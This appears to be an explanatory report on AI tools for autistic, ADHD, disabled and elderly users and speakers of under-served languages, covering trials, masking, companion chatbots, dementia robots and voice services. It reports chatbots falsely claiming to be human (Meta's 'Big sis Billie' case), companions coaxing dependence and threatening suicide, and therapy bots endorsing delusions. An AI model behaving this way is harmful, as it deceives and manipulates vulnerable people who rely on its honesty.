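Each participant had a 20-minute conversation with a human partner before the four weeks and another afterwards, and independent raters scored both. The Noora group responded empathetically at about 17% of suitable opportunities before and 51% after, while the waiting-list group hardly changed. In the second study, three autistic interns at a hospital also improved in short conversations with their job coaches. One made significant progress only after he could dictate his replies.

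Random assignment makes it likely that Noora caused the improvement in the first study. But the comparison group got no training, so we can't tell whether Noora works better than a human coach or a set of written exercises. The raters judged whether replies sounded empathetic, so we also don't know whether participants found conversation easier or more tiring.

Noora is also much less human-like than a companion chatbot. People wrote or checked its opening statements, and it doesn't hold open-ended conversations. Lynn Koegel, who helped start the project, told Dolan that it "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement".

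Some trials have involved people with ADHD too. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a systematic review of randomised trials, describes one in which a chatbot offering cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and information about ADHD improved adults' emotional regulation. In another, children with ADHD benefited about as much from reading with a chatbot as from working with a social worker. These programs also had a set purpose, so their results may not apply to someone who vents to ChatGPT every night.

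### Masking, and whether AI automates it

Masking is the suppression of autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Someone might force themselves to make eye contact, or add small talk to an email they would rather keep to one line. Masking takes constant self-monitoring, and researchers have linked it to psychological distress.

A chatbot that rewrites blunt messages can do some of this work for the user. One poster in Ma and colleagues' study found it so helpful that they eventually couldn't send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were "interacting with people through me" and called this "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues argue that the problem can get worse if coworkers respond well to the rewritten messages, because the user may then decide that their own way of writing is inadequate and use it less.

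*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that developers train models on the combined preferences of many raters, so the models learn majority norms and penalise other ways of communicating. In Carik and colleagues' study, autistic users most often raised the lack of a personal voice as a difficulty, and some found ChatGPT's replies too neurotypical.

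One reply is that people choose this help for practical reasons. The user with the unhelpful colleague wanted the colleague to fix something, and a polite message was more likely to work. Writing it without help would also have meant masking, and would have taken more effort. Some users don't feel they have to mask when they talk to a chatbot, so the same tool that helps them mask with other people may also give them a rest from masking.

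But autistic people often make this choice under pressure. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, cite Pearson and Rose's argument that masking is a response to stigma and not simply a personal choice. If someone could lose their job for being blunt, it is reasonable for them to soften an email with ChatGPT, but doing so doesn't change what the employer expects. The poster who could no longer write an email without the tool had a more serious problem.

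Haroon and colleagues built NeuroBridge, a program that teaches neurotypical people to communicate with someone direct and literal. It is based on the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so both should adapt. The user writes a message to Julia, an AI character, and the program offers three versions of it. If the user picks an ambiguous one, such as "Can you open the window?" when they want the window open, Julia may ask what they mean. The program then explains the misunderstanding and suggests a clearer message. Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and direct remarks that sound rude.

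Twelve neurotypical people tried it, and all of them said afterwards that autism is a social difference that "needs understanding by others". This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't test whether the participants later treated autistic people differently. Most participants also thought Julia portrayed autism accurately, though they may not have known enough to judge. An advisory board of autistic people had reviewed the scenarios, but a careless developer could teach users a stereotype that they would accept just as readily.

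### Telling a model that the user is neurodivergent

Gupta and Buryi tested whether models advise masking less when given information about the user. They put 24 questions to the chat version of GPT-5 and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded. Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile of a neurodivergent user's traits and preferences, and with that profile plus explicit instructions, including one not to advise masking. They used four profiles, for a total of 576 answers.

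Two language models then scored how strongly each answer encouraged masking, from 0 to 4. The average scores were:

| Model | No information | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, but the instructions reduced the scores by 36% and 44%. The averages are low partly because only one of the four question categories invited advice to mask.

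In one question, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave tips for behaving like a neurotypical person in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the idea of acting normal and offered to help the user work out what the boss meant. That may be better advice, but some users would prefer an answer to the question they asked. No neurodivergent people rated the answers, so the study can't show which ones they would find more useful.

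The profiles also cut hedging words such as "maybe" and "might" from about two per answer to fewer than one in every two answers, even without the extra instructions. Many autistic people prefer direct language, so this could make the answers clearer. But Gupta and Buryi didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the models dropped padding or useful warnings.

### AI as therapy

In the AFB survey, 8.8% of disabled respondents and 7.2% of non-disabled respondents had used AI for therapy in the previous two years, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common reasons for using it were constant availability (32%), anonymity (21%) and lower cost (17%), and 27% of those who used it had never seen a human therapist.

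Users said the chatbot helped them organise their thoughts, practise CBT skills and vent. One person with physical and mental health disabilities "felt less judged by a bot". Others found the replies canned, or got sympathy when they wanted practical advice.

Four people reported more serious harms, including dieting advice to someone with an eating disorder and replies that supported delusions or suicidal thinking. One respondent with several disabilities vented about their health, and the chatbot asked whether they had heard of the "death positivity movement". A warm tone wouldn't have improved that reply, because its content didn't fit what the person needed.

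Among people who had tried both AI and human therapy, 43% found AI less helpful, 29% found it more helpful and 14% found them equally helpful. These figures are a reasonable guide to users' satisfaction, but they can't show whether AI therapy made them better or worse. Silverman and colleagues don't say how many of these users were autistic or had ADHD.

### Companion chatbots, loneliness and dependence

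Some people want a friend more than a therapist. Carik and colleagues paraphrase an autistic poster who had no friends, was afraid of talking to people and felt less lonely after chatting with ChatGPT every day. That person may have gained something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. A poster with social anxiety came to think, after hours of conversation, that the AI genuinely cared about its users, which seems to be misplaced trust.

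According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to more loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect on dependence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites research by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Feeling heard helped explain the benefit, which suggests that a responsive, human-like manner matters for relieving loneliness.

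*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. About 12% said that companionship was their main reason for using it. These users reported lower well-being than the others, especially if they used it intensively or confided a lot. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it for companionship, so they may have turned to the chatbot because they were already lonely.

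In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 Character.AI and Replika chats donated by 110 adults, excluding those that were purely role-play. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or letting the AI make important judgements. At least one sign appeared in 63% of the chats, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Evidence of harm appeared in 10.5% of the chats. People who donate their chats may not be typical users, and the study could detect only harms that showed up in the chats.

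Some AI companions seem to encourage dependence. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The chatbots coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but none of the practical benefits described above require a chatbot to claim that it has needs.

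No study seems to report loneliness or dependence separately for disabled users of companion chatbots, let alone for autistic people or people with ADHD. Zhang and colleagues accounted for age, gender, relationship status and the size of people's social networks, but not disability. The general findings could be wrong for these groups in either direction. Someone who finds human conversation exhausting might benefit more from a companion chatbot, or might find it easier to withdraw from other people altogether. Some laws on companion chatbots may require reminders that the companion is a machine. These would help users who forget this, but a person can know it and still be dependent.

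## Is human-like design deceptive when the user may forget it is a machine?

Human-like design can be deceptive, most clearly when a chatbot tells a confused person that it is real, as one of Meta's did in 2025. It is less clear whether a machine deceives someone just by seeming alive or caring. Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an intention to mislead, and about whether comfort can justify a false belief. Trials of companion robots for people with dementia show modest benefits at best, and much of the evidence concerns a robotic seal that doesn't talk. So there is little reason so far to think that a machine must pass for a person to be helpful.

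### Forgetting a notice, and making one's own decisions

A notice at the start of a conversation works only if the user reads it, understands it and remembers it. Someone with dementia or a brain injury may understand that they are talking to a computer but forget it ten minutes later, so repeating the notice could help. Someone with an intellectual disability may remember the notice but not know what "generated by AI" means, in which case they need plainer words.

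A diagnosis alone doesn't show that a person is unable to decide whether to use such a machine. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless shown otherwise, and it treats capacity as specific to a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage her investments but able to decide whether she wants a talking robot in her room.

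Supported decision-making means helping a person to make a decision instead of making it for them. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires countries to provide access to such support. A supporter might show the woman the talking companion switched off and then on, and explain in short sentences that it is a machine and that a company may keep what she tells it. They could let her try it at a time of day when she is usually alert, and ask again later in case she has forgotten or changed her mind. She can choose it even if her supporter thinks it is silly.

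This doesn't settle every case. A supporter can steer the person towards the answer the supporter prefers. Some people with advanced dementia can't express a decision even with a lot of help, so someone else has to decide based on what they seem to enjoy and what they would probably have wanted.

### A robotic seal in dementia care

PARO is a robot from Japan modelled on a baby harp seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, responds to touch and sound, moves its tail and flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and makes noises like a real seal pup.

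*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of PARO. It included 415 people with dementia, aged about 85 on average, in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes so that residents in different groups wouldn't come across one another's seals. In nine homes, residents had a working PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, they had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, which made it a plush toy. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care.

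The researchers then coded videos of the residents. The table gives the differences after ten weeks as Cohen's d, on which Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium:

| Outcome | Working seal compared with toy | Working seal compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| More positive talk | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
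| More pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Less time with a neutral expression | No significant difference | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation | No significant difference | 0.12 | No significant difference |

The working seal held people's attention much better than the toy, but it didn't clearly improve their mood or agitation more than the toy did. The three groups didn't differ significantly on an agitation questionnaire that care staff filled in.

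Residents may not have to be deceived to benefit, since they may enjoy holding something soft and heavy without thinking it is alive. The comparison can't settle this, because the trial didn't measure what residents believed, and some people might mistake even a motionless toy for an animal. But it suggests that care homes should try a cheap toy before assuming that a person needs a lifelike robot.

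### What the other trials add

*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of randomised trials. Robots reduced agitation by 0.36 standard deviations and reduced anxiety, though the anxiety result came from two studies with 102 people in total. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, quality of life or cognitive function. The 15 papers they reviewed came from only nine trials, and several described the same participants.

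A larger review, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), is less encouraging. It included 34 papers on randomised trials, with 2,476 participants who ranged from autistic children to people with dementia. The estimated effect on agitation was almost the same, at 0.32, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly harmful to a benefit of 0.71. Kim and Jeon used a statistical correction that widens the margin of error when there are few trials, and this estimate came from only four, all of PARO.

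Kim and Jeon found a significant effect only for neuropsychiatric symptoms (0.44), a category in which they included some agitation and anxiety scales. That result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. The largest effect in the six trials, 1.05, came from a trial of robot pets with only 63 people in the analysis. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of the evidence as low for these symptoms and very low for everything else, and they recommend using robots only alongside human care.

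A pleasant robot also doesn't necessarily improve someone's life overall. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* found seven robot studies that measured quality of life in dementia. Two reported a significant improvement, but in another, quality of life declined significantly in the group with PARO.

### Companions that talk

The evidence for talking companions is thinner. In a Japanese trial by Sugiyama and Nakamura, which Fan and colleagues include, people played shiritori with a robot for ten minutes, three times a week, for 11 weeks. In this game, each player says a word that begins with the last sound of the previous word. Only 22 people took part, 14 with the robot and 8 without, so one or two people doing unusually badly could change the result.

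A Spanish trial compared NAO, a small humanoid robot, with PARO and with usual care, in groups of 30 to 38 people. Fan and colleagues combined this trial with others and found that neither humanoid nor animal robots significantly improved cognition or quality of life. They conclude that a robot's appearance makes no difference, but there are too few trials to support that.

In a promising trial, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the talking robot Pepper with older people in care homes. Kim and Jeon estimated that emotional well-being improved by 1.14 standard deviations, but the plausible range is wide, from a small effect of 0.23 to a very large one of 2.04.

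Most of these robots offered structured activities or limited dialogue. We can therefore infer little from their results about a companion based on a large language model, which can discuss anything for hours, remember a user's family and produce declarations of love.

Kim and Jeon's review doesn't list people with intellectual disability as a separate group. In a small British trial from 2021, Emma Smith and colleagues gave smart speakers to about half of 43 adults with intellectual disability. After roughly 12 weeks, listeners who didn't know the participants found that the speech of those with the devices had become modestly easier to understand than that of the others. The devices plausibly helped by giving people practice and immediate feedback, since a smart speaker plays a song only if it recognises the request, and it can do this without seeming like a friend.

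### The man who went to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a woman who was really a Meta chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using chat transcripts from the family. Wongbandue had never regained his full mental focus after a stroke in 2017, and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis that a company could have checked.

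The chatbot he talked to on Facebook Messenger was "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. The conversation was only about a thousand words long. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot said it had feelings for him and suggested meeting. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

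Meta put a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. Meta also put "AI" in small type beneath the persona's name. The profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. The police told the family that they couldn't stop him. He hurried off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

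Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", the celebrity whose likeness an earlier version had used. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children and said it was revising the standards. It hadn't changed the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after the death, Billie was still telling a Reuters reporter that it was real.

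One case can't show how common such harm is, and the fall was an accident. We also can't know whether an honest answer would have kept him at home, though his daughter thought it probably would have. But when he was in doubt, he asked, as a careful user should. The reply contradicted the label and was much more prominent. Unlike a clear voice or patient turn-taking, a false claim to be human doesn't make anything more accessible to a disabled user.

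In July 2026, two US senators cited the case in letters to AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The senators requested information for the Senate Special Committee on Aging, including how each company allows for users who may have a cognitive impairment, and whether it checks that older and disabled users can tell AI responses from human ones. They also asked whether companies can alert relatives to worrying conversations. An alert might have helped Wongbandue's family, who found the chat only after his fall. But alerts could also expose a disabled adult's private life to people he has good reason to keep it from, so they would be much easier to justify if he had agreed to them in advance.

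### Does deception require an intention to mislead?

On one view, to deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you know is false. A chatbot probably has no such intention, so any intent to deceive would have to come from its designers. PARO's makers wanted to comfort people. If a resident believes the seal is alive, she is mistaken, but on this view nobody has necessarily deceived her.

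Amanda and Noel Sharkey argued against this view in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021). They focus on the person deceived, and argue that a robot's appearance and behaviour can deceive someone even if nobody intended it. They think such deception is wrong when it leads to harm, whether or not the designer gains from it.

The wider literature is also divided. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies, only six of them empirical. Marchegiani, one of the philosophers it discusses, thinks it unclear whether human-like chatbots always deceive people in the strict sense. He thinks the main problem is the false beliefs themselves, which undermine people's ability to run their own lives. Ferrario and colleagues similarly conclude that human-like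 cues matter ethically because of their risks, such as confusion, misplaced trust and dependency, and not because of deception as such.

It may not matter much to a designer whether human-like design counts as deceptive. Intent affects how much we should blame a company, but a foreseeable false belief is enough reason to change a product. Horwitz's reporting doesn't suggest that anyone at Meta wanted Wongbandue to travel to New York. But a company that lets a romantic chatbot claim to be real and propose meetings can foresee that someone will believe it.

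### People who know it is an illusion

People enjoy plays and conjuring tricks without being fooled. Some work that Ferrario and colleagues review applies the same idea to chatbots, including one article that draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. If a user knows that the chatbot's affection is make-believe and enjoys it anyway, the illusion isn't necessarily a problem. Many users of companion chatbots probably fit this description.

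This defence depends on the user still knowing that the companion is a machine. Someone might understand this on Monday but be waiting for the companion to visit on Thursday. Wongbandue doesn't seem to have been playing along. According to Horwitz, he never expressed a wish for romantic role play, and he kept asking whether Billie was real.

A user may also only partly understand that a robot is a machine. A resident might call PARO "just a toy" and then worry that it is cold. She may be pretending, as people do with dolls, or her understanding may come and go, so a single test could overstate or understate what she knows. Many of the studies in the scoping review recommend disclosing that a system is an AI, but Ferrario and colleagues point out that current work doesn't specify how disclosure should work over time, which is what matters for someone who forgets.

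### Can comfort justify a false belief?

In a 2006 article, *In the hands of machines?*, Robert and Linda Sparrow imagine an aged-care home in which robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, who need never deal with a human carer. IEET, a technology ethics institute, quotes the passage in an essay on their argument. The Sparrows' case against robot companions runs roughly as follows:

1. A robot companion comforts people largely because they believe that it cares about them.
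2. That belief is false.
3. People want others to care about them, and don't just want to feel as if they do.
4. So the robot doesn't give them what they want, however happy they are, and it is wrong to mislead them into thinking it does.

In a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow argues that such a home would be a dystopia even if the engineers succeeded, because robots can't give residents respect and recognition.

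In his reply, *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, Coeckelbergh (2015) accepts that such scenarios usefully draw attention to what matters in care. But he thinks they are misleading because they assume that deception in care is always wrong, and that robots necessarily deceive people by replacing the real world with a virtual one. He also objects that they assume future older people will have the same interests and computer skills as today's. This last objection has become more persuasive, since people who used chatbots for years before developing dementia may understand them better than Wongbandue did.

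The first step of the Sparrows' argument, that the comfort comes from believing the robot cares, also looks doubtful for PARO. If a switched-off seal lifts people's mood about as much as a working one, the comfort may not depend on that belief. The step is more plausible for a chatbot that says it loves the user, because those words mean little unless someone feels the love.

The third step seems right for most people, but it doesn't rule out every kind of comfort. If a woman in a care home has visitors on Sundays and a robot on weekdays, the robot isn't depriving her of human care. It would be if the home cut staff because the robot keeps her quiet. Keeping her human contact may therefore matter more to her than whether she sometimes thinks the robot is alive.

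Human carers of people with dementia already face a similar choice. Someone may ask where his mother is, decades after she died, and the truth may cause fresh grief each time. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* considers an 85-year-old man with dementia who asks his AI carer about his dead parents. It recommends avoiding the question or redirecting the conversation, with deception only as a last resort. This seems sensible, but redirection would be a poor response to "Are you real?" Honesty there is usually harmless, and the person may be about to act on the answer.

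Protecting people from illusions can be disrespectful. If a man with dementia enjoys a robotic cat, taking it away because he might think it is alive denies him a pleasure to satisfy someone else's standard of truth. Most people would think it outrageous to ban an adult without dementia from watching a sentimental film. Wongbandue's widow, who had more reason than most to object, said a companion that helped older people out of a slump would be fine, but she objected to the romance.

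A carer who worries about paternalism should therefore first ask the person what they want, with whatever support they need. Moyle and colleagues did something similar. They obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from relatives of those who couldn't, then asked each resident for verbal agreement at every session, so a resident who had forgotten the seal since the last session could still refuse it.

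### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels of deception, based on whether a machine claims to be human-like, to have agency (goals of its own) or to have selfhood (feelings and a lasting identity). Each claim builds on the one before. A silent robot vacuum cleaner makes none of these claims, but if it says "I love to vacuum!" it makes all three.

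Suppose a manufacturer is designing a device to remind someone with dementia to take tablets. The four levels might look like this:

| Level | What the device does | Babel and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Beeps and flashes a light | No claim to human qualities |
| 1: transparent | Says "I'm just a machine. It's time for your six o'clock tablets." | Should be the standard for most uses |
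| 2: implicit | Says "I've been thinking about your health, and you should take your tablets now." | Needs a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
| 3: explicit | Says "I'll be very upset if you don't take your tablets." | Only in rare cases where it is absolutely necessary |

For most users, Level 1 seems best. A beep may mean nothing to someone who has forgotten what it is for, so speech gives them access to the reminder. Level 2 adds little that they need. Babel and colleagues suggest that Level 3 might be permissible for persuading someone to keep taking medication such as chemotherapy, if they have consented in advance. But if the device fails to register that the person has taken their tablets, they might take a second dose because they can't remember the first and don't want to upset the device.

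A plain sentence in a human-sounding voice, such as "It's time for your six o'clock tablets," is hard to classify under the framework. It makes no claim to agency, which fits Level 1, but it doesn't remind the user that a machine is speaking, which Level 1 also requires. Many accessible devices probably talk like this. Under a strict reading, they would have to add a disclaimer to every sentence, which could tire or confuse the people they are meant to help.

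Babel and colleagues are also inconsistent about intent, since they define deception as a deliberate act but count unintentional human-like design as deception. Because their levels describe the machine's claims, a device can stay at Level 1 while its user comes to believe that a nurse is speaking. To detect this, the manufacturer would have to ask users more than once who they think is talking. Repeated reminders that it is a machine might help, if they don't cause distress.

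At every level, Babel and colleagues want the user or a guardian to give explicit consent in a conversation that covers examples and risks. This is much better than a clause buried in a user agreement. But the conversation needs repeating for someone who forgets it, and turning straight to a guardian would skip the support that might let the person decide. Big sis Billie belongs at Level 3 because it claimed both to be real and to have feelings, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that anyone asked Wongbandue to consent to that.

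## What do speakers of under-served languages gain and risk from AI that speaks as they do?

AI that speaks as they do lets speakers of under-served languages ask questions and fill in forms without reading, typing or switching to a dominant language. Users mostly like the services described below, but it isn't yet clear whether the services improve harvests or health. The main risk is that the software mishears a question or answers it badly and the user can't tell. The effect of confident wording also varies by language, so a warning that works in English may not work in Japanese. The evidence so far on having a machine imitate its users' own dialect is discouraging. In one experiment, Black Americans relied slightly less on a chatbot that wrote in African American English.

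### Why speech matters

In India, people have to complete a form to get almost any social benefit, but more than half of women in the poorest fifth of the population can't read at all. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) explains that health workers therefore enrol people one conversation at a time. The number of people who get help depends on how much time the workers have.

Even people who can read may have trouble writing to an AI in their own language. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), many of the world's 7,000 or so languages are mainly oral, with little written material and no standard spelling. Someone who learned to read in English at school may have no settled way to write a question in the language they speak at home. Keyboards can be another obstacle. Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, uses letters such as ɖ and ŋ, which an English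 keyboard doesn't have.

Simply hearing information in one's own language may provide much of the benefit. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a randomised trial in Mali with 451 farm households in 80 villages. Some farmers received seven recorded phone lessons in Bambara, on subjects such as composting and pest control. The lessons required no literacy, internet access or AI, and the farmers' awareness of the methods rose by 16%.

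However, a farmer can't ask a recording what is eating her maize. She might get an answer from a conversational service, but only if it recognizes her speech. Dalmia and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred pressing phone keys to using poor speech recognition, and another in which a well-designed speech system outperformed phone keys, both for people with little schooling and for those with more.

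### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe five farming services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. They give the example of a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who phones to ask in Swahili when she should plant. The call goes through these steps:

1. Speech recognition turns her question into Swahili text.
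2. Translation software turns the text into English.
3. The system classifies the question as one about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast. A language model writes an answer using the forecast and a library of farming advice.
4. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili.
5. A synthetic voice reads it out, five to eight seconds after she asked.

A mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. Suppose speech recognition, translation and answering are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake. All three would then be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the return translation and the synthetic voice are also each right 90% of the time, all five steps would be right about 59% of the time. For the first three steps to all be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 96.5%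 of the time.

Real errors don't follow such a simple pattern. A language model may work out from the rest of the sentence that a garbled word was "beans". But if the speech recogniser mistakes one crop for another, the later steps can all work perfectly and still produce a clear answer about the wrong crop.

Dalmia and colleagues measured this effect in FormBharo, a voice agent that fills in an enrolment form over the phone. They are piloting it in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a charity that runs health programmes for mothers and children. For their tests, five Hindi-speaking women recorded answers in quiet and noisy conditions, close to the microphone and far from it, and the researchers assembled the recordings into 960 simulated calls.

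When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a perfect transcript, it got 99.95% of the form's fields right. With transcripts from three speech recognisers, it got between 85% and 90% right. Most of the other leading models also started near 100% and fell to between 84% and 93%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 41 percentage points, comes from a single bad pairing of a language model with a recogniser.

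Some simple rules helped: the software asks again if a phone number doesn't have ten digits or a child's date of birth isn't in the past. But rules like these can't catch a plausible mistake, such as recording a woman as six months pregnant when she said five. The researchers didn't want the agent to repeat the caller's previous answer in its next question. This keeps calls short, but a woman who can't read the form may have no way to find out what the software recorded.

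Newer models can answer a Swahili question in Swahili without a separate translation step. Collis and colleagues expect this to reduce delays, and it leaves fewer places for errors to build up. But the answer depends heavily on how well the model handles the language, and developers no longer have an English version to check.

### Farmer.Chat

Farmer.Chat is an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green that accepts text, speech and photographs. It has more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026).

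60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users by phone. Of those asked, 82% called Farmer.Chat's recommendations "very trustworthy", and 87% of users said they couldn't easily find a good alternative. About two-thirds said they had taken some action because of an answer.

The researchers then compared what these farmers said they had done with what the app had told them. The action fully matched the advice in 39% of cases, partly matched it in 41% and didn't match it in 20%. In one mismatch, the app had recommended rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer reported buying pesticide. So people who say they trust an app and followed its advice may have done something else.

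The survey also provides little information about people who can't read. Half the respondents had been to university or a polytechnic, and only 1% had no formal education. When asked which features they found most useful, 80% chose text search and 19% chose voice. The people who need voice most were largely missing from the survey, so these figures don't show that it is unimportant. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports early observations from separate user tests in India and Kenya, in which voice mattered most to farmers with less education.

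All these results depend on what users say. Two randomised trials should provide better evidence, but neither has finished. Both are listed in the AEA RCT Registry. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial in 600 Kenyan villages, which runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a trial in 317 villages, which runs until the end of 2027.

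In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, Digital Green's own researchers M S, Singh and Pedapudi (2026) tested ten speech recognisers on voice queries that farmers and agricultural advisers had sent to Farmer.Chat, 10,934 in all. The lowest word error rates were 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia. The recogniser that did best in Hindi and Telugu had an error rate of 70.7% in Odia, so a developer who tested it only in the first two languages would not have seen this problem. OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 125.6% in Odia, which can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

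These recordings date from 2024 and early 2025, and current recognisers probably do better. Many of the recordings had other people talking in the background. For one system, keeping only the main speaker's words cut the Hindi error rate from 53.5% to 18.5%.

Across all the systems, about a third of the errors affected important farming terms. One recogniser transcribed *gehun*, Hindi for "wheat", as *gaon*, "village". A farmer who can read might spot this in a transcript and correct it, but one who can't would have only the spoken answer to go on. That farmer would probably notice an answer about villages, but might not notice if the software had swapped one pesticide for another.

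### A health service in three Ghanaian languages

KasaHealth is a voice-based app that gives young people information about puberty, contraception and sexual health in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Speech has an extra advantage here, because stigma can make young people reluctant to type such questions. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, had 50 people test it over five days in May 2026. The testers rated its parts as follows:

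| Part of the app | Rated good or excellent |
|---|---|
| Translation | 72% |
| Speech recognition | 70% |
| Synthetic voice | 58% |

Most testers (92%) would recommend the app, and all 26 health answers they rated in the app got a thumbs-up. But only one of those answers was in Ewe. Across the whole app, answers in Ewe got one thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer, and a teenager asking about contraception may not be able to judge whether the answer is medically correct.

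The researchers' speech recognition tests give more reason for caution. On recordings about adolescent health, the best recogniser they tried for each language got 56% to 64% of the words wrong. KasaHealth uses its own production software, so its error rate may differ.

Word error rates can make a transcript look worse than it is, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. If a recogniser transcribes "take one tablet daily" as "take one tablit dayly", half the words are wrong but only 2 of the 21 characters are, counting spaces. Researchers also report a character error rate, which was around 20% for those recognisers. Many of the wrong words were probably close to the right ones, and a language model might still interpret them correctly.

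Vocabulary is a harder problem. The largest collections of transcribed speech in these languages are readings of the Bible, which rarely contain the modern words for contraception or sexually transmitted infections. Some English health terms have no local equivalent. Moore and colleagues conclude that recordings of people discussing sexual health would help more than a larger model or more computing power. Babu and Ramadugo (2026) similarly consider local vocabulary and accurate speech recognition key to developing the AI voice agent they describe for Indian farmers.

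### How many languages does speech recognition cover?

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which anyone can download, recognises speech in more than 1,600 languages. Over 500 of them had no speech recognition before. Keren and colleagues sorted the languages they could test by how much transcribed speech they had for training, then counted how many had a character error rate below 10%:

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Error rate below 10% | Share |
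|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

This is a big advance, particularly for the middle group, where about ten hours of recordings were usually enough to bring the error rate below 10%. But the average error rate in the bottom group was 18%. If the errors fell at random, only 37% of five-letter words would be entirely right. Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but such a transcript would still be hard to rely on for a dose or a date.

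The number of languages a system supports is a poor guide to how well it works in any one of them. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared three speech recognition models after further training in six African languages. Microsoft's Phi-4, which originally supported only eight languages, had the lowest character error rate in four of the six. Meta's older MMS model, which covers over 1,100 languages, came second overall.

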